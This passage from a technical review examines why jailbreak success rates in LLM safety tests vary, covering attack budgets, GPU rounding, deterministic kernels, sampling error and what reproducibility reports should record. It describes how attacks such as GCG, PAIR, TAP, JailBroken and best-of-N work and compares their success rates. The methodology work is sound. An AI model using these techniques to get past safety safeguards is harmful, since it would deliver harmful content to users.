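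Researchers run searches of very different sizes. GCG (greedy coordinate gradient), a well-known attack, works like the example and uses gradients to suggest candidates. Nguyen and colleagues ran it for 250 steps with 512 candidates each, a total of 128,000 candidates. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) used 10 steps with 128 candidates each, a total of 1,280. Both sets of results are labeled GCG, although the first search was 100 times as large as the second.

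If the model doesn't fit in memory, the experimenter may attack a 4-bit copy, which can refuse noticeably more or less often than the original. An attack string found on the copy may also fail on the original.

### Rounding and nearly tied candidates

A search ranks its candidates by loss, which here measures how far the model is from starting a compliant reply. If two candidates have almost the same loss, adding the same numbers in a different order can reverse their ranking. The next step starts from the candidate the search kept, so two searches that differ in one choice may test different strings from then on, much as greedy replies diverge after a near-tie.

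Near-ties should be common with so many candidates. If 512 losses are spread evenly between 1 and 2, neighbouring losses are about 0.002 apart. BF16 numbers in that range are 0.0078 apart, so about four candidates would share each BF16 value, and the program would have to break the tie by an arbitrary rule, such as list order. Computing the loss in FP32 removes most exact ties, but the loss still depends on logits that may carry 16-bit rounding errors. Batch size affects the order of addition and therefore these errors, so splitting the candidates into smaller batches can change which one wins.

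This is an inference from how the searches work. Testing it would require running the same search with the same seed, steps and candidates on two types of GPU, then recording where the chosen strings first differed and whether the success rate changed. None of the attack-method comparisons discussed here did that.

If the inference is right, rounding should act much like the seed changes in Alotaibi and Ahmed's repeated attack, which produced a churn of about 15%. There is no obvious reason for rounding to favour one search method over another, so it probably adds noise to a ranking without biasing it. Limits on time and memory are more likely to bias it, since they consistently disadvantage attacks that need more computation.

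### Counting operations

One way to remove the effect of GPU speed is to give each attack the same number of operations instead of the same number of minutes. Ehghaghi and colleagues argue for this budget and compare it to the work factor in computer security, which measures how much computation an attacker needs to break a system. The number of operations depends on the attack and the models it uses, not on the GPU, the kernels or the batch size. It also puts different kinds of work on one scale, including gradients, candidate tests and calls to a second language model.

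They tested three attacks on 200 harmful requests with ten seeds, allowing each attack up to ten steps. Besides GCG, they used PAIR, in which a second language model keeps rewriting the request, and JailBroken, which chooses at random from eight fixed ways of disguising it. On three models, PAIR had the highest success rate after ten steps, but JailBroken needed fewer operations to succeed on half the requests:

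| Model | PAIR, success | JailBroken, success | PAIR, operations to reach 50% | JailBroken, operations to reach 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu3-8B (DPO version) | 75% | 67% | 79.9 trillion | 40.9 trillion |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 97% | 94% | 38.9 trillion | 22.8 trillion |
| Qwen3-4B | 98% | 86% | 31.3 trillion | 21.2 trillion |

An attacker with a small budget would therefore prefer JailBroken on all three models, while one who could run all ten steps would prefer PAIR. A table of final success rates shows only PAIR's advantage.

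The reported totals may leave out some of the judge's computation. By the study's formula, one call to its 8-billion-parameter judge with 1,800 tokens of input takes about 29 trillion operations. Every request needs at least one such call, but JailBroken's reported total is below that on two of the three models. Counting the judge in full would add the same amount to each step of either attack, which could change their ranking if one needed more steps.

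The size of the model under attack also affects the comparison. On the smallest Qwen2.5 model, with 0.5 billion parameters, GCG needed 2.4 times as many operations as JailBroken to succeed on half the requests. On the 7-billion-parameter version, it needed 17.5 times as many. GCG runs the target model more than a hundred times per step, so the computation it needs rises steeply with the target's size, whereas much of the computation in the other attacks comes from models whose size stays the same. GCG will therefore look much more competitive to a laboratory that can fit only a small target in memory than to one with a larger GPU.

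Boreiko and colleagues also counted operations but reached a different conclusion about which kind of attack is strongest. Across ten models, the average success rate was 89% for random search over tokens, 28% for GCG and 13% for PAIR. The order stayed the same when they added a filter that rejected prompts containing very rare pairs of tokens and adapted the attacks to it. They concluded that searches over tokens clearly outperform attacks in which a language model writes the prompts. Ehghaghi and colleagues found that PAIR did at least as well as GCG on every model where they ran both.

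The small size of the GCG search probably explains part of this disagreement. GCG tried only 1,280 candidates per request and may have stopped long before reaching its highest success rate. The studies also used different target models, and Boreiko and colleagues gave every model a safety-focused system prompt, which may have hindered PAIR more than GCG. Counting operations shows how much computation each attack used, but not how well it would have done with more.

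Ehghaghi and colleagues argue that a hardware-specific factor converts operations into time or money, so attacks should rank the same on those measures as they do by operations. That holds only if the factor is the same for every attack. They acknowledge that operation counts leave out memory speed, delays and how much of the work can run in parallel. Two attacks with the same number of operations can therefore take very different amounts of time on the same GPU.

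### Counting calls to the target

Outsiders can't count the operations a hosted model performs, because the company doesn't disclose the model's size or how it runs. *Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) proposes limiting the number of replies an attack may request from the target model, a limit that doesn't depend on the laboratory's own GPU. Every attack on a hosted model has to make such requests, and anyone can count them. They are also scarce in practice, because companies limit how fast a customer can send requests and may suspend an account that keeps sending harmful ones.

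He and colleagues tested 11 attacks with up to 100 calls per request and found that the ranking depended on the number of calls allowed. On Llama-3.1-8B, they compared TAP, in which a language model explores a branching tree of rewritten prompts, with best-of-N, which makes random changes to the request and tries again. After 5 calls, TAP had succeeded on 60.5% of requests and best-of-N on 43.5%. After 100 calls, TAP had succeeded on 91.5% and best-of-N on 96.0%. One fixed template from a third attack succeeded on 62% of requests with a single call, a higher rate than best-of-N or PAIR reached in the first ten calls.

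Giving both attacks 100 calls made the comparison fairer, but which attack did better still depended on the model. Best-of-N also beat TAP on two open models from OpenAI, by 34 and 48.5 points, while TAP won by 30.5 points on GPT-4o and by 1.5 on Llama-3.1-70B.

A limit on target calls does not count the rest of an attack's work. ReNeLLM, which uses a language model to rewrite the request and place it in a new scenario, had the highest average success rate, 98.7%, and needed an average of only 3.9 target calls, partly because it rewrote prompts repeatedly before sending them. In a separate test with up to 20 target calls, it made an average of 18.7 calls to the language model that writes the prompts, and TAP made 49.6. Those calls usually run on the laboratory's own GPU, so an attack can make few target calls and still be slow on modest hardware. He et al. report the two kinds of call separately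 for this reason. No attack that used a language model made the fewest calls of both kinds.

This budget suits attacks on hosted models better than attacks that use a model's weights. The 500-step search at the start of this section would use 256,000 calls if each candidate counted as a call, but just one if only the final reply counted. Neither number allows a sensible comparison with an attack that generates 20 replies.

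### Discounting extra steps

Another approach keeps the usual success rate but gives less credit for successes that take longer. Menon and Cheng (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, argue that each additional call gives the company running a model another chance to notice the attack and intervene. A failed attack scores 0, and a successful one scores

1 − 0.2 × (K / N)²,

where K is the number of calls after the first one and N is the maximum allowed. An immediate success scores 1, and a success that uses the full allowance scores 0.8.

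They applied this to GCG, PAIR and PAP, which rewrites the request persuasively and tries only once. The discount moved PAIR from ahead of PAP to behind it on two of the three models:

| Model | PAIR, success rate | PAIR, discounted | PAP (no discount) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 17.0% | 13.6% | 16.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 31.0% | 24.8% | 25.0% |
| Zephyr-7B | 60.0% | 48.0% | 60.8% |

These reversals are weak evidence about the attacks. On Vicuna, PAIR succeeded on 17 of 100 requests and PAP on 16 of 99, so PAIR originally led by a single request. On Mistral, PAP leads by 0.2 points after the penalty, but a penalty of 0.19 instead of 0.2 would have kept PAIR in front. Menon and Cheng chose the size of the penalty rather than estimating it from how often companies detect attacks.

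PAIR's discounted rate is always exactly 80% of its original rate because it used all 20 of its allowed steps every time. GCG lost only 15 to 16% of its score, although it ran for 250 steps, because the study counted only the steps up to the best string it found. Because the formula divides the steps counted by each attack's own allowance, an attack that uses all 20 of its allowed steps loses more of its score than one that uses 125 out of 250. This is hard to reconcile with the aim of penalising exposure to detection.

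### How the arrangement of attempts reversed a ranking

Even a count of attempts doesn't fully describe a search. Nguyen and colleagues tested two attacks on Vicuna-7B with 50 harmful requests. One, DeepInception, places the request in a fictional scenario. The other repeatedly rewrites the request. In the original setup, for each request, DeepInception got one reply, while the rewriting attack ran five separate searches of up to five rounds each. DeepInception succeeded on 32% of requests and the rewriting attack on 64%.

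The researchers then gave DeepInception five replies per request and limited rewriting to a single search of up to five rounds. DeepInception's success rate rose to 66%, and rewriting's fell to 16%. DeepInception now led by 50 points, whereas rewriting had previously led by 32. The choice of 50 requests would not easily explain either lead, given their size, although the researchers did not repeat the runs.

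The experiment doesn't show how much of the change came from the number of attempts, because rewriting also lost four of its five starting points, and a search that starts badly may never recover. The two attacks still differed in computation too, since rewriting makes extra model calls to produce and check its prompts.

Predicting the new results from the old ones would also have been wrong. If each reply from DeepInception had an independent 32% chance of success on every request, at least one of five replies would succeed on about 85% of requests. The actual rate was 66%, probably because some requests are much harder than others and extra attempts help little with the hardest ones. Researchers therefore need to test attacks at the budget of interest, or at several budgets, rather than adjusting a result from another budget.

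A laboratory with slow hardware might cut five searches to one just to finish on time. In this case, a similar cut accompanied a complete reversal of the ranking.

### How closely published success rates reproduce

*Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) measured how much an attack's success rate changes when someone else runs it. It used AI agents to turn 30 published attacks into working programs, then ran each one with the original requests, target model and judge where possible. The average difference from the published rate was only +0.26 percentage points, because increases and decreases largely cancelled out. Ignoring direction, the average difference was 5.7 points. Individual results ranged from 16 points below the published rate to 20 above, and six attacks differed by more than 10 points.

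These figures may make reproduction look slightly easier than it is. When a result fell more than 10 points short of the published rate, an agent looked for mistakes in the program and tried to correct them, but it did not do this for results that came out too high. For the six attacks with the largest shortfalls, the corrections reduced the average gap from 16.2 points to 7.6.

Hardware was probably not the main cause of the differences. Most of the target models were hosted, so Fang and colleagues could not control the GPUs that ran them, and the companies may have updated their software since the original experiments. Details of the attack programs seem to have mattered more. For five attacks, the researchers compared programs that the agents wrote from the paper alone with programs they wrote after also reading the original code. The average success rate was 66.5% without the code and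 86.3% with it, compared with 77.0% in the papers. For one attack, the code made a difference of 48.6 points. The code mainly supplied details that the papers left out, such as default settings and the exact format of the prompts. The 20-point overshoot came partly from better handling of retries, so even a faithful copy of an attack can have a larger effective budget than the original.

Success rates can differ far more between studies that weren't trying to match each other. Boreiko and colleagues found that PAIR succeeded on 4% of requests to Llama-3.1-8B, while He and colleagues found that it succeeded on 79.5%. The studies used different judges, system prompts and attack-writing models, and He and colleagues allowed 100 calls. Without these details, a reader who knows only the attack and the target can infer very little about the success rate.

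### Which differences are too small to interpret

When one laboratory tests two attacks on the same requests, the smallest difference it can reliably detect is roughly

2 × √(d / n),

where n is the number of requests and d is the share of requests on which only one of the attacks succeeds. If d is 30%, the difference has to be at least 15 points with 50 requests, 11 points with 100 and 8 points with 200. Many of the leads in published tables are smaller than this.

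By this formula, TAP's 17-point lead after 5 calls in He and colleagues' results is reliable for any possible value of d. Best-of-N's lead after 100 calls is 4.5 points, or nine requests out of 200. The two success rates put d between 4.5% and 12.5%, so the smallest detectable difference is between 3 and 5 points. Best-of-N clearly caught up with TAP, but its lead may or may not be real.

When two attacks' rates come from different papers, the gap must be much larger to show which attack is stronger. The 30 differences that Fang and colleagues list have a root-mean-square size of about 8 points. If the errors in the two papers are independent, the error in the gap between their rates is about 8 × √2, or 11 points. A lead of less than about 20 points could then easily disappear if one laboratory reran both attacks. This assumes that each paper describes its settings clearly enough to copy,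 but the results for PAIR on Llama-3.1-8B suggest that papers often don't.

An attack timed on an H100 has to be nearly twice as fast as one timed on an A100 before it can be called faster, unless someone has measured the conversion factor for that attack and model. Rounding matters much less. Changing the batch size, which affects rounding, altered at most 2.4% of labels in Kadadekar's tests of 15 models. On its own, that could reverse only a lead of a few points, but the effect of batch size on the search itself has not been measured.

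These margins apply only if the attacks had the same budget. Otherwise, a 30-point lead may exist only because one attack tried more prompts. Testing more requests would make the estimate of that lead more precise but wouldn't make the comparison fair.

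## Should experimenters remove the variation or measure it?

Removing the variation is better for finding out why a particular reply changed, because an engineer can test one possible cause at a time when the system repeats exactly. For estimating how often a model complies with harmful requests, it is usually better to leave the numerical noise in and test more prompts. The noise adds little to the error in the estimated rate, and the tools that remove it slow the model down and don't make results match between laboratories with different GPUs.

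### What exact repetition is good for

Suppose a laboratory updates its inference engine, reruns a refusal test and finds that 12 of 500 labels have changed. Nobody can tell which of the 12 changes came from the update if a few labels already changed on every rerun of the old setup. But if the old setup always repeated exactly, the update caused all 12, and the engineers can undo parts of it until the original replies return. *LLM-42* lists similar uses for exact repeatability, such as finding bugs that appear only with certain batches.

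Exact repeatability also helps auditors. An auditor who has a company's record of a harmful reply can send the same request again. If the system repeats exactly, a different reply means that the record, the model or the settings are not what the company described, whereas on an ordinary server the reply might differ only because the server was busier.

Thinking Machines adds that engineers who get used to small unexplained differences may dismiss real errors. When a test narrowly fails, they may be tempted to widen the tolerance instead of looking for the cause.

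When runs repeat exactly, experimenters can prove that a change caused a flip, but not that the change was important. Kaya's runs repeated exactly, and the harmless 8-bit copies still flipped 3 to 10% of labels. The 12 labels in the example could all have been near-ties that flipped because the new engine adds numbers in a different order.

### Seeds and framework settings

Fixing the seed has no effect on greedy decoding, and it doesn't fully control sampling either. According to *LLM-42*, PyTorch's standard sampling function can give different results when the batch changes, even with a fixed seed. SGLang, a widely used inference engine, replaced it with a function that chooses the token with the largest value of

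z_i / T + g_i,

where z_i is the token's logit, T is the temperature and g_i is random noise computed from the request's seed. The noise follows a distribution, called Gumbel, that gives each token exactly the same chance of winning as ordinary sampling would. Other requests no longer affect the random numbers, but a rounding error in a logit can still change the winner if two totals are nearly equal.

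Users of a hosted model have less control. Joshi and colleagues note that OpenAI lets customers set a seed and returns a "system fingerprint" to help them notice changes to its systems, but promises only "mostly consistent" results.

PyTorch and TensorFlow also have settings that make certain operations avoid algorithms whose results vary between runs. These help with training and gradient-based attacks, both of which may use atomic additions. But Yuan and colleagues warn that a language model's output can still vary with these settings on. The settings don't stop the software from choosing a different method for a different batch size.

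### FP32 and LayerCast

Computing in FP32 shrinks the rounding errors without changing the order of addition. Unlike fixing the order for each batch size, it also reduces differences between GPU types, but it roughly doubles memory use and running time.

Yuan and colleagues developed LayerCast to reduce the memory that FP32 needs. It stores the weights in BF16 and converts each one to FP32 just before the multiplication that uses it. The weights of a 7-billion-parameter model then take up 14 GB instead of 28 GB. Total memory use was 34% lower than with ordinary FP32, and fewer than 3.4% of replies diverged across batch sizes and GPU counts. LayerCast still does all its arithmetic in FP32, so it is unlikely to save much time.

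Neither method guarantees identical replies, because two logits can be so close that even an FP32 rounding error reverses their order. A model tested in FP32 may also give different replies from the BF16 version that most people use.

### Batch-invariant kernels

Batch-invariant kernels add each list of numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, so the rounding errors remain but are the same every time. For matrix multiplication, Thinking Machines uses one tile size and one type of instruction for every batch. For attention, it fixes the size of each section of the cache instead of the number of sections. A cache of 1,000 tokens always divides into three sections of 256 and one of 232, however busy the server is.

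This reduces speed because the fixed method is rarely the fastest for a particular batch. Thinking Machines measured the figures in the first row of the table below with an 8-billion-parameter model on one GPU, and *LLM-42* reports those in the other rows for a different model of the same size.

| Workload | Ordinary kernels | Batch-invariant kernels |
|---|---|---|
| vLLM, 1,000 replies of about 100 tokens | 26 seconds | 55 seconds at first, 42 with better attention |
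| SGLang, median wait at 12 requests per second | 2.15 seconds | 4.64 seconds |
| SGLang, median wait at 18 requests per second | 2.84 seconds | 10.6 seconds |
| SGLang, 11 requests at once | 931 tokens per second | 415 tokens per second |

In the last row, only one of the 11 requests needed a repeatable reply, but all 11 slowed down because the engine processes them together. A laboratory that runs its own tests can avoid mixing requests that need repeatable replies with those that don't, and the wait for each reply matters less to it than total running time. *LLM-42* reports that SGLang's deterministic mode lowered throughput by 24 to 36% when processing 4,096 requests as one job. At that rate, a safety test that normally takes 10 hours would take about 13 to 16.

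Estimates for single operations vary more. Thinking Machines found that its matrix multiplication was about 20% slower than NVIDIA's standard library, while *LLM-42* reports that the same kernels reached a peak speed 63% lower on one layer of Llama-3.1-8B. Part of the slowdown is probably because the kernels don't use some features of newer GPUs, so better engineering could reduce it.

*LLM-42* reports that both vLLM and SGLang had adopted batch-invariant kernels by January 2026. Experimenters can therefore use these kernels without writing their own, but they have to turn on batch-invariant mode and check that it supports their model and GPU.

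### Checking tokens after generating them

*LLM-42*, from researchers at Microsoft and the University of Washington, avoids most of the slowdown by using the fast kernels first and checking their work. Since batching rarely changes the next token, most of the fast output is already correct. For each request that needs a repeatable reply, the system goes through the following steps:

1. It generates a group of tokens, for example 64, with the ordinary kernels.
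2. It runs the model over the whole group again in a batch of fixed size, so the order of addition is always the same.
3. If the second pass agrees, it keeps the tokens. Otherwise, it keeps those before the first disagreement, takes the next token from the second pass and discards the rest.
4. It replaces the cached keys and values with those from the second pass, then continues.

The fourth step is necessary because two runs can choose the same tokens but store slightly different numbers, which could change a later token.

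Checking is fast because the model can process known tokens in parallel, whereas it has to generate new ones one at a time. In the test with 11 requests, throughput was 911 tokens per second, slightly below the ordinary 931. When every request needed a repeatable reply, the system recomputed at most 11% of tokens and was faster than SGLang's deterministic mode on seven of eight workloads. These results come from one 8-billion-parameter model on one type of GPU.

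*CoRun* (August 2026) proposes padding small batches with dummy entries to keep the batch size constant. Many ordinary kernels give a request the same result wherever it sits in the batch, as long as the batch size stays the same. With padding, the software can therefore keep using the fast kernels for matrix multiplication, the source of most of the slowdown from batch invariance.

### Why two laboratories can still disagree

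None of these methods makes results match across GPU models or software versions, because a batch-invariant kernel fixes the order of addition only on a given system. Thinking Machines says its own demonstration may return a different number on a different GPU or version of PyTorch.

The number of GPUs also matters, unless the software fixes how they combine their partial sums, as Zhang and colleagues' kernels for vLLM do. *LLM-42* notes that one common method, which passes the sums around a ring of GPUs, adds them in a different order for different positions in the batch. Laboratories that need identical replies should therefore use the same GPU model, number of GPUs, software versions and kernels.

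### A deterministic reply is one of several possible replies

Fixing the order of addition selects one set of rounding errors from many equally legitimate ones, so it doesn't make the result more accurate. Joshi and colleagues give the example of a recipe in which "eggs" has a 0.500 probability of coming next and "butter" has 0.499. A deterministic system might choose "eggs" every time, which would hide how close the choice was.

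The same thing can happen to a safety label. Suppose a model complies with 30 of 100 harmful requests on any system, and for five others, complying and refusing are so nearly tied that rounding decides between them. The measured rate could be anywhere from 30% to 35%. A laboratory with a deterministic system might get 33% on every run and mistake this agreement for certainty about the rate.

A more important limitation of a greedy test is that it records only one reply to each request. Deployed chat models usually choose tokens at random, so users see many different replies to the same request.

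### The argument against deterministic inference

In *Stochastic CHAOS* (January 2026), Joshi and colleagues argue that "deterministic inference kills" because it hides a model's uncertainty, its alternative ways of reasoning and its rare dangerous replies. They call identical output under any load "bitwise determinism" and would rather have "distributional reproducibility", in which the frequency of each kind of reply stays the same across seeds, hardware and batches, and "semantic stability", in which the meaning and safety of replies stay the same even if the wording changes.

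Their safety argument starts with a request whose greedy reply is harmless, so a greedy test records no risk. But if each randomly sampled reply has a 1% chance of being harmful, 16 independent attempts have a 15% chance of producing at least one harmful reply. Anyone with a "regenerate" button can make 16 attempts, so a single greedy reply can badly understate the risk.

The calculation is correct, but it doesn't support their broader claim that greedy tests systematically underestimate risk. If 60% of the sampled replies to a request are harmful and the greedy reply is also harmful, a greedy test puts the risk at 100%, but the risk from a single sampled reply is 60%. Larsen's models complied least often at a temperature of 1.0. Greedy tests are most likely to understate the risk when an attacker can try many times.

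Joshi and colleagues also define an "illusion index", the share of the risk over several attempts that a greedy test misses. They report that the index rises with a model's capability and with the number of attempts. The second increase follows from the index's definition, because more attempts can only raise the chance of at least one harmful reply, while the greedy result stays the same.

Their experiments on other tasks don't test deterministic kernels. In one, they reworded questions from GLUE, an older set of language-understanding tests, and measured how much of its original accuracy each model kept. Claude kept 79 to 82% with one greedy reply and 85 to 91% with a majority vote over ten sampled replies. In another, Mixtral-8×22B satisfied all the instructions for a summary 49% of the time with greedy decoding and 68% with a search over eight samples. Both comparisons change the temperature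 and the number of replies together, so they can't show which change helped, and neither change depends on whether the arithmetic is repeatable.

Deterministic arithmetic is compatible with random sampling. With SGLang's seeded function and batch-invariant kernels, an experimenter can draw 16 different replies using 16 seeds and reproduce them all later. Thinking Machines used exactly repeatable arithmetic for reinforcement learning, which needs varied replies to learn from. The argument in *Stochastic CHAOS* is therefore a good reason not to rely on one greedy reply, but it only weakly supports keeping rounding noise, which matters mainly at near-ties and can't replace proper sampling.

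Joshi and colleagues accept much of this. They distinguish deliberate sampling from numerical noise, and they call deterministic modes indispensable for debugging and for checking that an update has not broken anything. But they object to making determinism the default for deploying and evaluating models.

They also warn that an attack that succeeds once against a deterministic system will succeed every time. This is a drawback for a public service, though ordinary batching noise would provide little protection because it rarely changes a verdict. The repeatability is an advantage for an experimenter who needs to study the attack.

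### Advice for sampled and greedy tests

If the experimenter has the resources, Yuan and colleagues recommend using random sampling with several runs and reporting the average score, the average answer length and error bars. For a single greedy run, they recommend FP32. They add that tests with 16-bit arithmetic and few questions generally need more runs.

Their results show how much averaging helps. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B in BF16, the standard deviation on AIME'24 was 9.15 points with greedy decoding. When they sampled answers at a temperature of 0.7 and averaged 16 runs in each of six configurations, the standard deviation was 1.7 points. With 64 runs, it was 0.4 points.

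They attribute most of this remaining variation to limited precision, but sampling alone could explain it. With 30 problems, random draws can produce a standard error of up to 2.3 points over 16 runs and 1.1 over 64. For the same model, FP32 gave 1.2 points over 16 runs and 0.7 over 64, which was less variation than BF16 over 16 runs but more over 64.

For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the FP32 averages were identical in all six configurations, probably because fixed seeds and small rounding errors led to the same random draws each time. This agreement doesn't make the average a better estimate of the model's true accuracy, and new seeds could give a different average. BF16 therefore probably doesn't need many more runs than FP32 to estimate a rate.

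### How large the errors are

If an attack succeeds on a share p of n independently chosen prompts, the standard error of its success rate is

√(p(1 − p) / n).

A 40% success rate measured on 100 prompts has a standard error of 4.9 percentage points. Kadadekar's confirmed flip rate for batching was 0.16%, so even if every flip went the same way, the success rate would move by only 0.16 points. The test would need about 94,000 prompts to have a standard error that small.

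Comparing two conditions on the same prompts removes much of the error, because a prompt that gets the same label both times contributes nothing to the difference. When the shift is small, its standard error is approximately

√(churn / n).

With 10% churn and the 562 prompts used in Kaya's forced-start test, the standard error of the difference is 1.3 points when both conditions share the same prompts. If each condition used its own 562 prompts and the success rate was about 40%, the standard error would be 2.9 points. Reducing it to 1.3 points would take nearly five times as many prompts in each condition.

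Repeating a test reduces the error from random sampling but not the error from having few prompts. Suppose that, in a large collection of requests, an attack always succeeds on 28%, never succeeds on 48% and succeeds half the time on the other 24%. Its overall success rate is 40%. If the test uses n prompts and R independently sampled replies to each, the standard error is

√(B / n + W / (nR)),

where B is the variance in success rates between prompts, here 0.18, and W is the average variance between replies to the same prompt, here 0.06. More replies shrink only the second term. The table gives the results in percentage points. Its last column leaves out the first term, which is appropriate when the question concerns only the prompts on the list.

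| Prompts | Replies to each | Error for requests in general | Error for this list only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 4.9 | 2.4 |
| 100 | 5 | 4.4 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 20 | 4.3 | 0.5 |
| 500 | 1 | 2.2 | 1.1 |

Five replies to each of 100 prompts take as much computation as one reply to each of 500, but leave twice the error in an estimate for harmful requests in general. Repetition is very effective if a second laboratory only wants to check a published rate on the original 100 prompts. The replies must be randomly sampled, because repeating a deterministic greedy test doesn't reduce the error in either case.

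### When the average hides changed answers

Individual answers can change even when the overall rate is precise and stable. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Dataset-Level Metrics Attenuate Non-Determinism*, studied this in diffusion language models, which fill in masked text over several steps instead of writing one token after another. They tested two 8-billion-parameter models on three sets of multiple-choice questions, using BF16, FP16 and an 8-bit format. The standard deviation of accuracy across the formats was at most 0.3 points.

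Some answers nevertheless changed. When asked what is likely in regions where winds blow from the ocean to the shore, the model answered "frequent hurricanes" in the 8-bit format and "cold temperatures" in the other two. The correct answer was "heavier rainfall", so the change didn't affect accuracy. On one set of questions, a model had exactly the same accuracy on A100 and H100 GPUs, but it may have got different questions right on each, since changes from right to wrong can cancel out changes from wrong to right.

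Fang and colleagues also report a "sample-level" standard deviation, mostly between 0.3 and 0.5, as evidence of much greater instability in individual answers. This number mainly reflects the mix of right and wrong answers across questions. If a model scores 78.24%, marking each answer as 1 or 0 gives a standard deviation of √(0.7824 × 0.2176), or 0.413, even if the model never changes an answer. The study reports 0.4127 for an ordinary language model with that score, in a test where changing the temperature had no effect on accuracy. Their direct count of changed answers is better evidence, and it showed that some answers flipped when they varied the batch size and other settings.

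Safety labels can hide changes in the same way. If one run gives a vague harmful reply and another gives detailed instructions, a judge may label both harmful, which leaves the rate and the churn unchanged. An experimenter who cares about such differences has to compare the replies themselves.

### Choosing a method

To trace a cause, an experimenter should use exact repetition. This means running the unchanged test twice to confirm that the replies match, then changing one thing at a time on the same GPUs and software. Batch-invariant kernels are worth the slowdown here, because a single unexplained difference can lead the experimenter to the wrong cause.

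Repeated and paired runs are better for estimating or comparing rates. Experimenters should sample at the temperature users will encounter, use several seeds and give both conditions the same prompts. If the rate is meant to cover harmful requests in general, extra computation should go to new prompts before more replies to old ones. At the slowdown measured for SGLang, testing 100 prompts deterministically would take as long as testing about 130 to 155 with ordinary kernels. At a 40% success rate, the larger sample would reduce the standard error from 4.9 percentage points to between 3.9 and 4.3, while removing batching noise would leave it at about 4.9.

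A laboratory can also combine the two methods by measuring the rates with ordinary kernels, then using batch-invariant kernels to rerun only the prompts whose labels changed unexpectedly, as Kadadekar did with 55 cases. The slower kernels add little to the total computing time because they process only a small part of the test.

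## What should a reproducibility report record?

A reproducibility report should let a second laboratory repeat a safety experiment, and let readers work out what changed if the two results differ. In tests of finished chat models, the judge, the attack's budget and the exact model file have had the largest measured effects, so a short report should start with them. The GPU and software versions usually matter less, but a script can record them in a few seconds when the test begins.

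### Which fields to record first

The table below ranks the fields by how much they have changed published results. Most of the figures come from tests of refusals and attacks. The figure for the evaluation program, which formats the questions, sends them to the model and scores the answers, comes from MMLU, a knowledge test. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) cites two published MMLU scores for LLaMA 65B, 63.7 and 48.8, which differed because of the evaluation programs used.

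| Rank | What to record | Measured effect | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Judge and scoring rule | Average attack success of 20.0%, 26.8% or 68.3%, depending on the scoring method | Nguyen and colleagues |
| 2 | Attack budget and how the attack divides it | One attack's success rate rose by 34 points and another's fell by 48 | Nguyen and colleagues |
| 3 | Exact model file | Some 4-bit copies hardly changed, while one GPTQ copy refused 51 points less often | Kadadekar's audit of quantized models |
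| 4 | Exact prompt and evaluation program | 15 points on a knowledge test | Batzner and colleagues |
| 5 | Sampling settings and seeds | About 15% churn when an attack ran again with new seeds | Alotaibi and Ahmed |
| 6 | Batch size and kernels | 0.16% of labels after manual review, and up to 2.39% in automated scoring of the most fragile model | Kadadekar |
| 7 | GPU model and count | Standard deviation of 0.8 to 1.6 points on 500 mathematics problems in BF16, with batch size also varying | Yuan and colleagues |

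The ranking is only approximate because it mixes churn, shifts and a standard deviation. The figures for the judge also include a crude list of refusal phrases, and two laboratories that both use language models as judges would probably differ by less. Neighbouring rows could therefore swap places, but the gap between the first three rows and batch size is too large for these problems to explain. Kadadekar similarly advises laboratories to check the effects of quantization first, then batch size, then the other requests in the batch.

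The GPU belongs near the top of the ranking if the tester stops an attack after a fixed time. The ranking also doesn't apply to experiments that train a model. Those reports should give much more prominence to the number formats, framework version, compiler settings and seeds, since a single compiler setting determined whether training succeeded in Nazemi and colleagues' experiments.

### The model and the software that runs it

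The next table lists the fields that describe how a model produced its replies. A hash is a short string computed from a file's contents, and changing any part of the file almost certainly changes the hash. CUDA is NVIDIA's software for running programs on its GPUs, and the nvidia-smi command displays information about those GPUs.

| Field | Why it matters | How to obtain it |
|---|---|---|
| Model name, revision and file hashes | Copies that share a name can behave very differently | Compute a hash of every weight file |
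| Quantization method, group size and sample text | A different sample text halved one copy's exam score | Keep the script that made the copy or the publisher's description of it |
| Precision of the weights, arithmetic and key-value cache | Quantizing the cache alone cost one model 15.2% of its refusals | Save the engine's start-up log |
| TF32 setting | FP32 multiplication may use only ten mantissa bits | Print PyTorch's settings for matrix multiplication and for convolution |
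| Chat template and system prompt | A date or a duplicated marker changes the input | Save the token IDs that the model received |
| Temperature, other sampling settings and seeds | The engine may fill in missing values with its own defaults | Set every value explicitly and log it |
| Reply limit | The judge may miss harm in a reply that stops early | Log the limit and the reason each reply ended |
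| Inference engine, attention implementation and compiler settings | Each can change the order of addition or where rounding occurs | Save the launch command and start-up log |
| Batch size, scheduler and caching | They affect how kernels divide up sums | Save the engine's settings and the start and end time of each request |
| Deterministic or batch-invariant mode | It determines whether exact repeats should match | Save the setting, then run part of the test twice |
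| Driver, CUDA and library versions | An update can change kernels and default settings | Run nvidia-smi and save a lock file or container |
| GPU model, memory and count | They affect the choice of kernels, the batch size and the speed of an attack | Run nvidia-smi |
| Parallel layout | Dividing a weight matrix among GPUs changes the partial sums | Save the launch command |
| Sharing of the GPU or server | Other work can change the batch size or the order of atomic additions | List the other jobs and any GPU partition |

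Recording what the software did is safer than recording what the experimenter asked it to do. For example, a configuration file might leave the attention implementation on "automatic", while the start-up log shows which one the engine used. For prompts, the equivalent is to save the token IDs. If two laboratories sent the same request but got different replies, comparing the IDs would show whether a template or tokenizer had altered the input.

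Batch size is harder to record because the engine's setting is usually only an upper limit. A server that can process 32 requests together may process 32 at one step and 5 at the next. Even Kadadekar, who tried to process particular requests together, could not confirm most of the groupings. An experimenter who can't log the actual batches should at least record how many requests were running at once and in what order the program sent them.

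A lock file lists the exact version of every library. A container packages the libraries with most of the operating system, and its hash identifies the whole package. Neither includes the GPU driver, which is installed on the machine that runs the container, so the report has to give the driver version separately.

### The judge and the attack

If the judge is a language model, the report needs every field in the table above for the judge as well. It also needs the judge's instructions, the definition of each label, the number of verdicts per reply and the rule for replies that the judge declined to label. A sample of human labels lets readers estimate how often the judge was wrong, ideally separately for harmful and harmless replies.

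Comparisons of attacks need another set of fields, because two attacks with the same name can do very different amounts of work.

| Field | Why it matters | How to obtain it |
|---|---|---|
| Steps and candidates per step | Published runs of GCG tested between 1,280 and 128,000 candidates per request | Count them in the attack's log |
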